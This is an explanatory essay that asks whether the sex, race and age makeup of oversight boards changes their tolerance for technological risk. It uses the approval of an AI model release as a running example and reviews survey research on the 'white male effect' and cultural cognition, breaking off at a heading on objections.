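# Does the demographic makeup of oversight boards change their tolerance for technological risk?

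## What boards decide when they accept a technological risk

An oversight board is a group with the power to approve, block, set conditions on or advise on an organisation's risky decisions. Examples include company boards, internal safety committees and the expert panels that advise regulators. For example, a company might train an AI model more capable than anything it now sells and want to release it next month. Staff would test the model for dangers and report their findings to the company's nine-member board. After the members had read the report, the chair would ask them to approve the release.

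Surveys in the United States have found that women and many non-white people judge technological hazards to be larger than white men do, a pattern researchers call the white male effect. Many people infer that a board with more women or minority members would be more cautious about technology, including AI. Demographic makeup here means the mix of sex, race or ethnicity and age among a board's members, not their expertise, politics or interests. AI companies are now giving boards more to do. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, aim to convene an independent board committee by 31 January 2027 to review whether they are keeping to the White House's AI accord, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

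A cautious membership's influence depends on the board's powers. If the board makes the decision, nothing goes ahead without its approval. A board with a veto can stop what management has chosen to do, while an advisory board can only argue, and management may ignore it. OpenAI combines these arrangements. According to its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group recommends safeguards and the company's leadership approves or rejects them. Under an agreement with the California Attorney General (2025), a committee of the nonprofit that controls the company can also halt a release, even one that the company's own risk thresholds would allow. The committee's chair testified that it has twice formally asked for a delay, as the campaign Not For Private Gain (2026) reports. By contrast, Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, found no clear answer in Anthropic's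 share prospectus about who has the final say on releasing a dangerous model.

Voting rules also affect which risks a board accepts. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, expect virtually all such boards to decide by vote. Suppose a board of nine needs five votes to act, and four members favour releasing a model, four oppose it and one abstains. The model is held back if release requires the board's approval, but it is released if the board can only stop it with a veto. A board's record of approvals is therefore a poor guide to its members' caution unless one also knows whether they were voting to approve or to veto.

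### Judging a risk and accepting it

A simple rule describes what a careful member might do with the papers. Approve the release if

B > p × L + m

where B is the expected benefit, p is the probability of a serious accident, L is the loss if the accident happens, and m is a margin for caution, the extra benefit that the member wants before agreeing to carry the gamble. The product p × L is the expected loss.

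Risk perception is how likely or how bad a person judges a harm to be, and it enters the rule through p and L. Risk preference is how willing a person is to take a gamble whose odds are known, and it enters through m. Risk tolerance is the highest level of risk that a person or board will accept. Under the rule, it is the largest expected loss that the benefit can still justify, or B − m. Finance models use a similar concept, risk attitude, which they define as the number of units of risk that a person will bear for one unit of return (*Origins and Functions of Perceptions of Risk*, 2020).

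Two board members can agree on the size of a risk and still disagree about whether to accept it. Suppose the board papers give a benefit of $500 million from releasing a model and a 1% chance of a serious accident that would cost $20 billion. The expected loss is $200 million, so the benefit exceeds it by $300 million. Two members, Novak and Ito, both believe these figures. Novak requires a margin of $100 million and votes yes. Ito requires a margin of $400 million, because the company cannot take back a model once others have copied it, and votes no.

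Larsen and Reyes, by contrast, want the same margin, $100 million, but disagree about the chance of an accident. Larsen puts it at 0.5% and Reyes at 1.5%, which gives expected losses of $100 million and $300 million. In a survey, Reyes would look three times as worried as Larsen. Yet both vote yes, because $500 million exceeds their expected losses plus the margin, which come to $200 million for Larsen and $400 million for Reyes. Reyes would have to put the chance at 2% before the vote changed. Board members can therefore differ widely in perceived risk and still vote the same way, though even a small difference can decide a close case.

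An outside observer sees members' votes and some common estimate of the danger, such as the staff's, but not each member's private estimate. If a member judges the expected loss to be k times the staff's figure, that member will accept losses of up to (B − m)/k on the staff's scale. A member with Novak's margin who thinks the danger is twice the staff's estimate will accept up to $200 million, and so will a member who trusts the staff's estimate completely but wants a margin of $300 million. The observer cannot tell from their votes which member is pessimistic about the facts and which is averse to risk.

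Psychologists have tried to separate how people perceive risk from how willing they are to take it by asking them how risky each option seems, then checking whether they choose the one they rated riskier. *Perceived Risk Attitudes* (Weber and Milliman, 1997) reports two experiments of this kind. In one, commuters chose between trains with uncertain arrival times. Their choices changed when the trains offered possible savings of time rather than possible losses, as many earlier studies of gambles would predict, but so did their ratings of which train was riskier. Once the experimenters allowed for the change in ratings, most commuters had the same attitude to risk in both situations. In the other experiment, people picked shares in a computerised stock market, losing money in one series of decisions and making money in another. Their choices and their ratings of the same shares' risks differed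 between the two series, but most people kept the same preference for risk as they perceived it. Weber and Milliman also cite research which found that entrepreneurs differed from other managers because they were too optimistic about the dangers, not because they liked danger more.

*Risk Perceptions in the US and Europe* concludes that individuals and groups differ far more in the risk they perceive than in their attitude to perceived risk. If that holds for boards, it slightly strengthens the inference about demographic makeup, because surveys of hazards measure perception, which would then be the part that varies. But it may not hold, because choices involving train times and share prices differ greatly from a decision to release an AI model. People may also treat different kinds of risk differently, which is why Weber, Blais and Betz (2002), in *A Domain-specific Risk-attitude Scale*,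 measured risk taking separately for financial, health and safety, recreational, ethical and social decisions. *Origins and Functions of Perceptions of Risk* also points out that judgments of risk, such as survey answers, lack the consequences that choices have. A board member's vote has consequences for the company and perhaps for the member's seat.

Companies do use rules of roughly this shape. Under OpenAI's May 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company considers the scale and probability of harm that remains after safeguards, adds "appropriate safety margins", and does not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds an acceptable level. The test does not explicitly include benefit, though whoever sets the acceptable level has presumably already weighed it. Ito's margin reflects a dislike of known odds, while OpenAI's allows for not knowing them. OpenAI has treated models as having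 crossed a danger threshold when it could not rule out that they had, even without direct evidence. AI has no long record of accidents from which to calculate p, so much of any real margin will be an allowance for unknown odds. A board member's willingness to accept gambles with stated odds may therefore be a poor predictor of how large a margin that member would want.

### Catastrophic and diffuse risk

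The value of the loss L depends partly on what a board member counts as harm. *The Psychology of risk* describes both the conventional view and its critics. On the conventional view, risk is the chance of injury, damage or loss, and experts can measure it objectively. The psychologist Slovic (1999), in *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science*, argued instead that danger is real but that any assessment of risk mixes science with values, so whoever defines the risk largely determines which option looks best. One can accept only part of this argument and still see how it applies to a board. A member who counts deaths and property damage will assign L a different value from a member who also counts lost privacy, even if both calculate correctly.

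The same board may face two kinds of AI risk, catastrophic and diffuse. A catastrophic risk is a small or unknown chance of very large, sudden and possibly irreversible harm, such as from a model that could help someone with basic training make a biological weapon. A diffuse risk is likely harm spread thinly over many people or over time, such as from a model that screens job applications and routinely gives slightly lower scores to applicants from one ethnic group. Fortune (2025) described the remit of OpenAI's four-person safety panel as ranging from systems that could help make weapons of mass destruction to chatbots that damage users' mental health.

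The approval rule can give a catastrophic risk and a diffuse harm the same weight. A 1% chance of losing $20 billion is an expected loss of $200 million, and so is a certain loss of $2 for each of 100 million people. The second case involves no gamble, so a member's distaste for gambling would not affect their judgment of it. Their judgment depends instead on whether they notice the harm and think it counts. Formal thresholds can also favour one kind of risk over the other. The definition of systemic risk in OpenAI's framework includes a contribution to more than 50 deaths or to $1 billion of damage "arising from a single incident". Separate $2 losses would not meet that threshold, however large their total. One group could easily worry more than another about diffuse harms but no more about catastrophes, and calling it "more cautious about AI" would then be too vague to predict its votes.

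### The inference as four premises

To get from surveys of the public to a prediction about the board of nine, one needs all of the following:

1. Demographic groups differ in how they judge technological risk.
2. The people whom organisations appoint from those groups differ in the same way.
3. A changed membership changes the group's decision.
4. What holds for the risks that researchers have studied holds for the risks of AI.

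The prediction depends on all four premises. The second fails if women in general see more danger in AI than men do, but women who run technology companies see no more than their male colleagues. New members might also be more cautious and still be outvoted. If a board would have voted seven to two to release a model, replacing two supporters with two opponents makes the vote five to four, and the model is still released. The fourth premise could fail even if many good studies had confirmed the other three, since most boards that researchers can study deal with debt, investments or court cases, and hardly any have had to rule on a danger that has never occurred.

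A board's makeup could matter even if one argument for its importance fails. For instance, new members may change how existing members vote, which researchers call a panel effect. Schuett and colleagues recommend boards that are diverse in gender, race and geography, partly because such boards are more likely to identify unprecedented risks. A board could spot hazards that others have missed without its women or minority members being more anxious about known ones.

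### Why a correlation is not enough

The third premise is a causal claim, and most of the available data are poorly suited to testing it. Suppose a researcher studies a thousand companies and finds that those with more women on their boards have steadier share prices. The women may have made the companies more cautious. Large companies may also have steadier shares than small ones and appoint more women, in which case size alone could produce the pattern. Or women with a choice of seats may prefer companies that are already steady. This problem is called endogeneity. Board makeup and risk may influence each other or share a hidden cause, so the correlation between them can mislead.

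Because of selection, the people who reach a board come to differ from the groups they belong to. *Women directors, firm performance, and firm risk* (Yang, Riepe and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with the "Lehman sisters" argument that banks with more women in charge would take fewer risks. The argument holds only if female candidates for bank boards are more risk-averse than male candidates. If banking attracts unusually bold women, appointing more of them could make banks riskier.

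Researchers can adjust only for factors recorded in their data, such as company size, and omitting an unmeasured factor can reverse a result. Yang and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which companies with more women directors performed better, but the relationship turned negative once the analysis accounted for each company's fixed characteristics. Averaging many studies does not help much if most share the same fault.

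Random assignment would be the best remedy. If a coin toss decided which companies got three extra women directors, the two groups would be alike on average in everything else, measured or not, and researchers could attribute a later difference in risk to the appointments. Companies will not choose directors this way. Experimenters can randomise the membership of small groups in a laboratory, but those groups seldom have much at stake.

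Difference-in-differences compares the change in a group affected by a new rule with the change in a similar group that is not affected. In December 2003, Norway passed a law requiring gender balance on the boards of public companies, and Yang and colleagues compared Norwegian companies with companies in Denmark, Finland and Sweden. As an invented example, suppose that a measure of risk fell from 30 to 24 in Norway and from 28 to 25 in the other countries. Subtracting their fall of 3 from Norway's fall of 6 gives an estimated reduction of 3 due to the law. The subtraction removes lasting differences between the countries and any shock that hit them all equally. The estimate relies on the assumption that, without the law, risk in Norway would have moved in parallel with risk in the other countries. Researchers can check whether the trends were parallel before the law, but they cannot observe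 what would have happened in Norway without it. A quota also brings in many newcomers at once, so its effect may reflect their being new as well as their being women.

An instrumental variable is an outside factor that shifts board makeup and should affect the outcome only through that makeup. The local supply of candidates might be one, because a company with its head office in a city with many experienced women executives will probably appoint more women, whatever its attitude to risk. If companies in such cities have 10 percentage points more women on their boards and score 2 points lower on a measure of risk, the estimate is a fall of 0.2 points for each extra percentage point of women. But if those cities also have safer industries, the estimate will include the effect of industry as well as that of women directors. The calculation cannot show whether this has happened, so researchers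 have to argue against it from knowledge of the cities and the companies.

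## The white male effect in surveys of technological hazards

The first premise holds that demographic groups differ in how they judge technological risk. The survey that gave the white male effect its name dates from the early 1990s. Flynn, Slovic and Mertz (1994), in *Gender, Race, and Perception of Environmental Health Risks*, drew on telephone interviews that 1,512 Americans gave between November 1992 and January 1993, with a response rate of 51%. The interviewees rated 25 hazards by the health risk that each posed to the American public. The list included technologies such as nuclear power, habits such as smoking, and environmental conditions such as radon gas. The researchers coded the answers as 1 for almost no risk, 2 for slight, 3 for moderate and 4 for high, and averaged all 25 into a hazard index. The group averages were:

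| | White men | White women | Non-white men | Non-white women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard index (25 items) | 2.8 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Nuclear power plants | 2.6 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Genetically engineered bacteria | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

White men's average rating on the index was 0.3 points below that of white women and non-white men, and 0.5 points below that of non-white women. "Moderate" and "high" are one point apart, so the typical gap is about a third of the distance between them, and all four averages are closest to "moderate". The gap was wider for nuclear power, at 0.4 to 0.6 points. For genetically engineered bacteria, white women also gave significantly lower ratings than non-white men.

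White men's ratings were significantly lower than white women's on all 25 hazards, and significantly lower than non-white men's on 20. White men were also less likely than everyone else to call any of the hazards a "high risk". The differences extended well beyond technology, and some of the widest concerned suntanning and stress, along with nuclear power plants and nuclear waste. Some of the narrowest concerned medical X-rays and computer screens. The responses therefore reflected a broad tendency to see the world as more or less dangerous, of which opinions about technology were one part.

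The non-white sample had only 214 people: 113 Black, 58 Hispanic, 28 American Indian and 15 Asian, all of whom spoke English. Flynn and colleagues concluded that non-white men and women, unlike their white counterparts, saw risks in much the same way, since they differed significantly only on stress. But the comparison included just 97 men and 117 women, and a moderate difference can easily fail to reach statistical significance in groups that small. The non-white women's index was 0.2 points higher than the non-white men's.

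White men in the United States tend to have higher incomes and more education than other groups, and either could explain their low ratings. The researchers adjusted for both, along with age, politics, children at home, sense of control over health risks and belief in the importance of technology. The correlation between being a white man and the hazard index had a magnitude of 0.33, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The adjusted coefficient was 0.31, so these factors explained very little of the gap.

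### The white men who rated hazards lowest

Flynn and colleagues next asked which white men produced the gap. Starting with the lowest scorer on the hazard index, they set aside white men one at a time until those who remained saw as much risk, on average, as the women and non-white men did. They had to set aside 246 of the 616 white men, which left 370.

The 246 had more education than the rest of the sample (43% had a college degree, against 26%) and higher incomes (32% had household incomes above $50,000, against 21%). More of them were conservatives (48% against 33%). They also had more trust in the people who manage hazards. Among them, 63% agreed that one can trust the experts and engineers who build, run and regulate nuclear plants, compared with 40% of the others, and 48% trusted government and industry to make the right decisions about technological risks, compared with 31%. Half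 disagreed that local residents should have the authority to close a badly run nuclear plant, twice the share among the others, and 29% opposed letting the public vote on issues such as nuclear power, compared with 17%.

Flynn and colleagues drew this profile by comparing unworried white men with everyone else, including people who were worried, and not with unworried women alone. People who rate risks as low may tend to trust engineers whatever their race or sex, in which case the comparison shows little about white men in particular.

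Later papers often attribute the effect to about 30% of white men. *Gender, race, and perceived risk* (Finucane, Slovic, Mertz and colleagues, 2000) gave that figure in summarising the 1994 work, even though its team included all three of the 1994 authors. In the manuscript that the journal accepted in June 1994, however, the group is 246 of 616 white men, or 40%. Using a different base does not give 30% either, since 246 is 35% of all the men and 17% of all the respondents who stated their race. The published abstract gives no share. A late revision to the article could explain the difference, as could a slip that other papers copied, but 40% is the share that follows from the counts.

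The method would find such a subgroup in any population with a lower average, so the exact share matters less than it seems. A correlation of 0.33 implies that white men's average score was roughly 0.7 standard deviations below everyone else's. If both groups' scores formed the same bell curve apart from that shift, removing the lowest-scoring 44% or so of white men would bring the average of the rest up to everyone else's. The actual figure of 40% is close to that. The 246 may therefore be the lower part of a distribution that is lower overall, rather than a distinct type of white man.

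### Later surveys in the United States

The most useful follow-up had many more non-white respondents. Satterfield, Mertz and Slovic (2004), in *Discrimination, Vulnerability, and Justice in the Face of Risk*, analysed a 1997–98 telephone survey whose organisers had sought out Black, Hispanic and Asian households. It covered 1,192 people, 520 of them non-white, and 19 hazards on the same four-point scale. White men gave the lowest ratings on all the hazards except motor vehicles, which non-white men rated similarly. The pattern was much the same when interviewers asked about risks to "you and your family" instead of to the public.

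The larger sample also changed the findings on non-white women, who rated 10 of the 19 hazards significantly higher than non-white men did and 11 significantly higher than white women did. A stricter statistical test reduced these counts to 2 and 8. Satterfield and colleagues concluded that white men were not the only atypical group, because non-white women gave somewhat higher risk ratings than the other groups. These results cast doubt on the idea that men and women differ only if they are white, though the difference seems smaller among non-white people.

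The category "non-white" also combines groups whose risk ratings differ. Black and Hispanic women gave higher average ratings than the men of their own groups on 13 of the 19 hazards, but Asian women did so on only 5. In another American survey, of white, African-American, Mexican-American and Taiwanese-American respondents, Taiwanese-American men, like white men, rated health and technology risks low. A result about "non-white" Americans in general is therefore not enough to predict that an Asian-American man will make a board more cautious.

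Using the 1994 method, Satterfield and colleagues had to set aside 48% of white men before the remaining white men matched the rest of the sample. This subgroup, too, had more education, higher incomes and more conservative politics. Finucane and colleagues found a different pattern of trust from the 1994 study and described the distinction between white men and others as "more complex than originally thought". By Satterfield and colleagues' account, white men in that study accepted that society could impose small risks on people without their knowledge, but they had only qualified trust in the institutions that manage risks and preferred to control risks themselves. A director with that outlook might well want more evidence before approving anything.

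Finucane and colleagues used the same data as Satterfield and colleagues, so their two papers count as one replication of the 1994 result. Slovic and Mertz also worked on both papers and on the 1994 study. But other teams have found similar patterns. *Gender, race, and perceived environmental risk* reports a survey in "Cancer Alley", a heavily polluted stretch of the Mississippi in Louisiana. There, the differences came mostly from two groups at opposite extremes, white men who accepted risks and Black women who were averse to them.

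Some of the racial gap may arise because people live near different hazards. In the 1994 sample, 45% of white respondents agreed that there were serious environmental health problems where they lived, compared with about 65% of non-white respondents. *Racial Differences in Perceptions of Air Pollution Health Risk* tested this explanation in Houston, Texas, by adjusting for residents' exposure to pollution and their social circumstances. The difference between Hispanic and white residents was no longer significant, but Black residents still perceived more risk than white residents did. Board directors who read the same report on the same AI model are judging the same hazard, so any part of the survey gap that reflects differences in local pollution should not carry over to their decision.

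The effect also depends on which hazards a survey covers. In September 2012 the Cultural Cognition Project (2012), a research group that studies how values shape beliefs about risk, surveyed a nationally representative sample of 800 Americans. White men worried less than others about climate change, as usual, but they worried more about the danger that high business taxes pose to health, safety or prosperity. Similarly, in nine Gallup surveys between 2001 and 2010, conservative white men worried less than other adults about the environment but no less about a range of other problems.

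These results weigh against the idea that the white male effect arises because white men choose lower numbers on any scale. They also show that findings about "risk" depend heavily on which hazards researchers choose to list. Most lists have consisted largely of pollution, radiation, chemicals and unhealthy habits. If they had included the danger that regulation will cripple an industry, white men might have looked like the cautious group. An AI board may hear warnings at the same meeting about both the harm a model could do and the harm a delay could cause. Researchers disagree about whether power, trust or cultural worldview explains the effect, but none of these explanations implies that it extends to every hazard.

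### Outside the United States

Women in many countries rate hazards higher than men do. Flynn and colleagues cite a Canadian survey in which women gave higher ratings to 37 of 38 hazards, the exception being heart pacemakers. *A Study of the Perception of Health Risks among College Students* reports that Chinese women students rated almost every hazard higher than their male classmates did.

Sweden is the best-known exception. A national survey of 1,472 people in the winter of 2005 found no significant difference between men and women in how much risk they perceived, but people with foreign backgrounds perceived more than natives did. The researchers attributed the first result to Sweden's relative equality between the sexes and the second to discrimination against immigrants. If inequality produces the gaps, demographic makeup would predict opinions about risk only where it also reflects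 differences in power and security.

The evidence for that view is suggestive but limited. Sweden differs from the United States in much besides sexual equality, so comparing the two countries cannot isolate one cause. A later analysis also complicates the finding itself. In *Vulnerability, values and heterogeneity*, Olofsson and Öhman (2015) used two Swedish national surveys from 2005 to 2008 and separated risks by type. Men rated known risks and "dread" risks, which feel uncontrollable and potentially fatal, lower than women did, but they rated "controlled" risks higher. These opposite differences can cancel out in an overall average. Olofsson and Öhman still concluded that sex seems to matter less in Sweden than in the American studies, and that how much it matters depends on the type of risk.

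Olofsson and Öhman's results for people with foreign backgrounds are more relevant to boards because they cover behaviour as well as opinion. This group saw controlled and dread risks as a greater threat than native-born Swedes did, but the two groups did not differ in behaviour once Olofsson and Öhman accounted for values and vulnerability.

### Recent evidence

Surveys from the 2020s still find differences between men and women. In 2026, *RF‐EMF Risk Perception and Trust in Radiation Protection Authorities* compared how about 2,170 people in Germany and Greece perceived the risk from the radio-frequency fields that devices such as mobile phones emit. Women perceived more risk than men, by 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations on the main measures in the combined sample. The gap was smaller in Germany (0.2 to 0.3) than in Greece (roughly 0.35 to 0.4 on the measures of feeling and of risk without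 precautions).

*The Social Distribution of Climate Change Risk Perception* (Chisty, 2026) is a newer test of the combination of race and sex, based on the answers of 5,620 Americans to a 2023 survey. Respondents said how strongly they agreed with five statements about climate change, and Chisty averaged their answers into a score from 1 to 4, where 4 is the greatest perceived risk. After adjustment for education, religion, marital status and other factors, women scored 0.25 points higher than men, and Black respondents scored 0.32 points higher than everyone else.

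The sex gap was much smaller among Black respondents. Chisty's model predicts a score of 3.27 for Black women and 3.16 for Black men, a difference of 0.11, while its figures imply a difference of about 0.3 among all other respondents. The interaction between race and gender in the model is negative, meaning that being both Black and a woman adds less to the score than the two separate differences would suggest, although Chisty describes the effect as compounded. The smaller gap fits the 1994 pattern, in which sex made less difference among non-white people. This is a limited test of the white male effect because the comparison group combines white respondents with Hispanic, Asian and other non-Black ones, and because the score concerns climate change, a politically divisive subject, rather than a range of technologies.

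The sex gap has therefore lasted into the 2020s, and at least one large American sample still shows it varying by race. It is harder to judge whether the gap has shrunk since 1993, because the surveys measured different things. The first survey found a gap of 0.3 points between white men and white women in their ratings of 25 hazards, while the later gap of 0.25 points is in agreement with statements about climate change. Measuring the change would require asking a new sample the original questions.

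### From a group average to one board member

White men's scores overlapped substantially with everyone else's, despite the difference in averages. In the 1994 sample, 124 of the 873 women and non-white men (101 white women, 16 non-white men and 7 non-white women) scored within the range of the 246 unworried white men. These 370 people made up almost exactly the least worried quarter of the sample, and about a third of them were not white men. The remaining 60% of white men were more worried than this quarter.

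Knowing someone's sex or race improves a guess about how much risk that person perceives, but the guess will often be wrong. Suppose one white man and someone from the rest of the American public were chosen at random in 1993. If scores in both groups followed bell curves with the gap that Flynn and colleagues found, the white man would have the lower hazard index about 69% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ. For a gap of 0.3 standard deviations, the top of the overall range in the study of Germany and Greece, a randomly chosen woman would perceive more risk than a randomly chosen man about 58% of the time.

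A correlation of 0.33 means that whether someone is a white man accounts for about 11% of the variation in scores. In the survey that Satterfield and colleagues analysed, race and sex together accounted for 13%. The rest is variation among people of the same race and sex.

If a nine-member board consisted of white men drawn from the general public, and three women from the same public replaced three of them, the board's expected average on the hazard index would rise by 0.1 points, because the women would average about 0.3 points more than the men. But scores within each group have a standard deviation of a little under half a point, calculated from the 1994 results, so the average of nine people drawn at random would typically vary by about 0.15 points by chance. Which particular women joined and which men left could easily affect the board's average more than the change in its gender makeup.

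A 0.1-point difference also does not translate into a vote. An answer of "moderate risk" does not specify a probability or a loss, so it cannot be used as p or L in the approval rule. Two people who choose "moderate" for nuclear power may have in mind accident rates that differ a hundredfold. For many hazards in the United States, the surveys support the first premise as a claim about averages across large groups. For a single seat, a candidate's answers to a few questions about the hazards the board will face would probably reveal more than the candidate's sex or race does.

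## Why white men report less risk: power, trust or worldview

The survey gap has different implications for boards depending on its cause. If sex itself makes women more cautious, they bring that caution to any board they join. But if women are more cautious because they usually have less control over technology, a board seat may remove the reason for their caution. Researchers have proposed four main explanations: biology or caregiving, power, trust and cultural worldview.

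### Biology and caregiving

The oldest explanation is that women worry more about health and safety because they give birth and grow up expecting to look after others. Flynn and colleagues also mention the idea that the threat of violence, such as rape, makes women more sensitive to other dangers. They object that a biological cause should also produce a gap between non-white men and women, yet the two groups gave similar ratings in their survey. Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2005), in *Gender, Race, and Risk Perception*, add that caregiving cannot explain why Black men rate risks much as women do, since nobody supposes that Black men are more caring than white men.

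Biology cannot explain the whole white male effect, because it does not account for the racial gap, but these objections do not rule out a partial role. The later survey with a larger non-white sample found some difference between non-white men and women, and discrimination could raise non-white men's risk ratings enough to hide part of a sex difference. If the biological account is right, a woman director will be more cautious than a man with the same job, pay and politics, and her race will make no difference.

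### Vulnerability and power

Flynn and colleagues instead favored the explanation that white men may see less risk in the world because they "create, manage, control, and benefit from ...". In their view, women and non-white men see the same technologies as more dangerous because they have less control and get fewer of the benefits. The 1994 data were not sufficient to fully test this explanation.

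Satterfield and colleagues tested part of this explanation in their 1997–98 survey. They measured vulnerability with six questions about matters such as discrimination, health and economic security. About half of non-white men and women said they often felt discriminated against, compared with 18% of white men and 21% of white women. Only 29% of white men thought that people like them were missing out on economic growth, compared with 41% of white women, 44% of non-white men and 55% of non-white women. The researchers also asked four questions about environmental injustice, such as whether minority communities have to accept more industrial pollution than others.

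People who felt vulnerable and saw injustice rated almost every hazard as riskier. Satterfield and colleagues checked how much of the race and sex gaps these feelings could explain. They used standardised coefficients, which put the strength of different factors on a common scale. Adjusting for vulnerability and injustice cut the coefficient for race from 0.22 to 0.10, but the one for sex only from 0.28 to 0.24. These feelings may therefore account for about half of the racial gap, but most of the sex gap remains.

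Two smaller findings also favour this explanation. The 34 white men with high scores on both vulnerability and injustice rated hazards about as high as women and non-white men with similar scores did, though 34 people are too few to settle much. Satterfield and colleagues cite research by Greenberg and Schneider, who found no clear sex difference among people living in neighbourhoods with several serious hazards.

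Seeing danger everywhere could still be what makes people feel vulnerable, rather than the reverse. One of the six vulnerability questions, about control over risks to one's own health, is close to a measure of perceived risk. None of the six covered whether respondents managed or profited from the hazards they were rating, which was the core of the original suggestion.

Directors of an AI company have some control over its technology, and many profit from it. If people see less risk because they currently hold power, female and Black directors should see about as little danger as their white male colleagues. But if risk perception depends on a lifetime of living with the harm from other people's decisions, some of the difference may remain after they join the board. Researchers can't use surveys of the public to tell which explanation is right, because few respondents have lived with that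 harm and then gained power.

### Trust in institutions

Most people cannot check a reactor or an AI model themselves, so how likely they think an accident is depends on how much they trust the people who manage it. The least worried white men in the 1994 study trusted engineers and officials more than other people did. They were also more likely to think that science could settle disagreements about the risks of nuclear power (62% versus 50%) and that society may impose a very small risk on people without their consent (32% versus 21%).

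None of these studies isolated the effect of trust, which weakens this account. Kahan and colleagues cite Satterfield and colleagues as evidence that sex and race still matter after allowing for people's sense of political power and confidence in the authorities. But the regressions they cite include vulnerability and environmental injustice, with no direct measure of trust. Trust may also result from seeing little risk, since anyone who already believes that nuclear power is safe has little reason to doubt the people who run it.

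For a board, the relevant kind of trust is trust in the company's own staff. A director who doubts the staff will think an accident more likely, whatever the director's sex or race. If executives help choose directors and favour people who trust them, new directors will probably share the confidence of the existing ones.

A theory of risk perception based only on trust in experts does not explain why the least worried white men also differed from everyone else on questions unrelated to engineers. For instance, 43% of them thought the United States had gone too far in pushing equal rights, compared with 31% of everyone else.

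### How the worldview theory works

The anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky proposed in 1982 that people's beliefs about danger follow from their beliefs about how society should be organised. Their theory sorts those beliefs along two scales.

One scale runs from hierarchy to egalitarianism. Hierarchical people think that rank, sex, family or office should help determine what a person may do and receive, and egalitarians reject this. In the American questionnaire that Kahan's team developed, agreeing that the women's rights movement has gone too far counts towards hierarchy. The other scale runs from individualism to solidarity. Agreeing that free markets meet people's needs better than government programmes counts towards individualism, and agreeing that society must ensure everyone's basic needs are met counts towards solidarity.

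Together the scales give four types. Hierarchical individualists resent outside interference but believe in rank. Kahan's example, in *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk*, is a cowboy who wants the government off his ranch but runs the ranch through a strict order of hands, wives, sons and daughters. Hierarchical solidarists want rank combined with mutual obligation. Egalitarian individualists want people free of both rank and interference, and egalitarian solidarists want equality backed by collective action.

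Once people accept that an activity is dangerous, they have grounds to restrict it and to think less of those who engage in it. Egalitarian solidarists already regard industry as a source of unfairness, so they readily believe that it pollutes. Individualists resist that claim because it invites regulation of markets, and hierarchists resist it because it implies that the people in charge are incompetent.

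People's views of the facts can follow their interests in this way because they get friends, esteem and practical help from groups that share their values, and can lose all three by disagreeing with the group. They are therefore inclined, without noticing it, to believe evidence that suits the group and dismiss evidence that does not. Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2007) call this tendency identity-protective cognition in *Culture and Identity-Protective Cognition*, the published version of the 2005 draft.

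According to the theory, men in a hierarchical way of life gain status by running industry and government, while women gain it mainly at home. Claims that industry is dangerous therefore threaten the status of hierarchical white men more than anyone else's. Egalitarians do not divide roles by sex this way, so the theory predicts no gap in perceived risk between egalitarian men and women.

### What Kahan and colleagues found

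To test these predictions, the team commissioned a telephone survey of 1,844 American adults in the summer of 2004. The survey oversampled Black respondents and had a response rate of about 42%. It included 32 worldview questions, and the researchers split each scale at its median to assign people to the four types. By this measure, 49% of white men were hierarchical individualists, compared with 31% of white women, 11% of Black women and 8% of Black men.

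Three questions, on nuclear power, global warming and pollution in general, formed a scale of environmental concern. The 2005 draft gives these averages, where a higher number means more concern:

| | Hierarchical individualist | Hierarchical solidarist | Egalitarian individualist | Egalitarian solidarist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 2.61 | 2.80 | 3.10 | 3.23 |
| White women | 2.90 | 3.07 | 3.28 | 3.35 |
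| Black men | 3.21 | 3.33 | 3.25 | 3.38 |
| Black women | 3.31 | 3.27 | 3.30 | 3.34 |

White men's average rises by 0.62 from the first column to the last, about twice the 0.29 gap between white men and white women who are hierarchical individualists. Among egalitarian solidarists, that gap shrinks to 0.12 and is not statistically significant.

The regressions gave similar results. After adjustment for age, income, education, politics and thrill-seeking, the standardised coefficient was 0.14 for being a woman and 0.05 for being Black. When Kahan and colleagues added the worldview scales, hierarchy had a coefficient of −0.27 and individualism −0.09. The coefficient for being Black fell to 0.02 and was no longer statistically significant, but the one for being a woman fell only to 0.11. A further model confirmed that the gap between men and women is wider among people with more hierarchical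 views.

Kahan and colleagues drew a stronger conclusion, that hierarchical white men account for all of the sex and race variation in environmental concern. When they added a separate term for these men to their model, the coefficient for being a woman dropped to 0.03. But this compares women of every worldview with mostly egalitarian men, because the new term removes hierarchical white men from the comparison but leaves hierarchical women in. In the table, white women are more concerned than white men in all four worldview types, and the 0.18 difference among egalitarian individualists is significant. Kahan later presented an adjusted analysis of the published data that again attributes the whole effect to hierarchical white men, but the simple averages better support the claim that they account for most of it.

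They also show that differences in worldview between men and women explain little of the sex gap. White women scored 0.30 higher than white men overall. If white women had kept their own mix of worldviews but given the same ratings as white men of each type, they would have scored only about 0.09 higher. The rest of the gap is between men and women of the same broad type. Splitting the scales at the median is crude, so women in the hierarchical groups may be less hierarchical than the men in those groups. But using the full scales also left about four-fifths of the coefficient for sex.

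Guns fit the theory much better. Respondents said whether guns make people safer or less safe, with higher scores meaning more perceived danger. Among white hierarchical individualists, men scored 2.05 and women 2.42. Among white egalitarian solidarists, men scored 3.05 and women 3.06. Adding worldview to the model raised the share of variation it explained from 27% to 40%.

Hierarchists were the more worried group when asked whether abortion endangers the woman's health. White hierarchical women worried more than white hierarchical men. Kahan and colleagues had predicted this because abortion rights seem to lower the status of motherhood. But worldview did not remove the racial gap, and Black respondents still saw more danger. The team suggested that many Black Americans hold traditional family views partly to rebut stereotypes, but they offered this explanation after seeing the results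 and called it conjectural.

The abortion result matters for boards because it is evidence against a general trait of caution. The Cultural Cognition Project estimates that hierarchical, individualist white men make up less than a sixth of Americans, and argues that they would worry more than others when regulation threatens their way of life. Its finding about white men and high business taxes is an example. A director with this worldview might doubt that an AI model will hurt anyone but feel sure that new safety rules would ruin the company.

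### Objections to cultural cognition

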